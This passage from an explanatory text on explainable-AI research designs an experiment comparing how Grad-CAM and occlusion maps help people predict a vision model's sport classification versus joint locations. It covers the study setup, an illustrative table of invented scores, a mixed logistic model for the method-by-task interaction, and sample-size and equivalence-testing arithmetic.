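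The review also shows how a comparison between tasks can go wrong. If people look for a bias in the classifier but check individual joints from the pose estimator, maps may seem useful only for classification, even though the difference could come entirely from what people were asked to do.

### A fair comparison of classification and pose

A fair comparison would change only the model's output. It could use photographs of people playing sports and one backbone, the shared layers that extract features from an image. From those features, one output head would name the sport and another would locate the joints. The backbone should stay frozen during training so that neither task changes the features. Grad-CAM could then use the same layer for both heads and produce maps of the same resolution.

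The explanation targets should also match. The target is the score of the predicted sport for the class and closeness to the predicted position for a joint, so neither depends on the correct answer. Participants should see the same colours and the same share of highlighted pixels in both tasks.

They also need a question that works for both outputs. Asking which direction a joint will move works only for poses, because a class score has no direction. Participants could study examples with maps, then see a new photograph that has no map but has two regions outlined, such as the racket and the left foot. They would choose the region that would change the model's output more if it were covered. Guessing gives 50% in both tasks. The researcher should choose pairs of regions for which people without maps score about the same on both tasks, so that maps could raise scores equally on each.

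Each person would do both tasks, with half starting on each, but see maps from only one method. Other groups would see no map or a control explanation. These invented scores show how the claims about order and benefit come apart:

| What people saw in the examples | Naming the sport | Locating a joint |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 60% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 64% |
| Occlusion | 68% | 68% |

Maps raise people's accuracy by an average of 10 points for the sport and 6 points for the joint. The order of the methods also changes, as Grad-CAM leads by 4 points in one task and trails by 4 in the other. This 8-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the method depends on the task.

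To test for it, the researcher can model the probability $P$ of a correct answer by person $i$ on photograph $j$, with method $m$ and task $t$:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu + a_m + b_t + c_{mt} + u_i + v_j$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline, $a_m$ is the effect of the method, and $b_t$ is the difficulty of the task. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ allow for differences between people and between photographs. If every $c_{mt}$ is zero, the methods differ by the same amount in both tasks on this scale. If any $c_{mt}$ is not zero, the order of the methods could still be the same in both tasks. For example, Grad-CAM could lead by 10 points in one and by 2 in the other. The researcher therefore still has to compare the methods within each task.

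Measuring an interaction requires many people. In Alqaraawi's 2020 study, people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If a person's scores on the two tasks are unrelated, the standard error of the interaction between two methods is $2 \times 11/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ people per method. A margin of error of 5 points then requires about 75 people per method, or 300 for four methods, not counting the control groups. Fewer people are needed if those who are good at one task are also good at the other.

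A non-significant interaction would not show that results carry over, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and claim that the results carry over only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. This takes more than 75 people per method. The researcher should also repeat the study with a second backbone.
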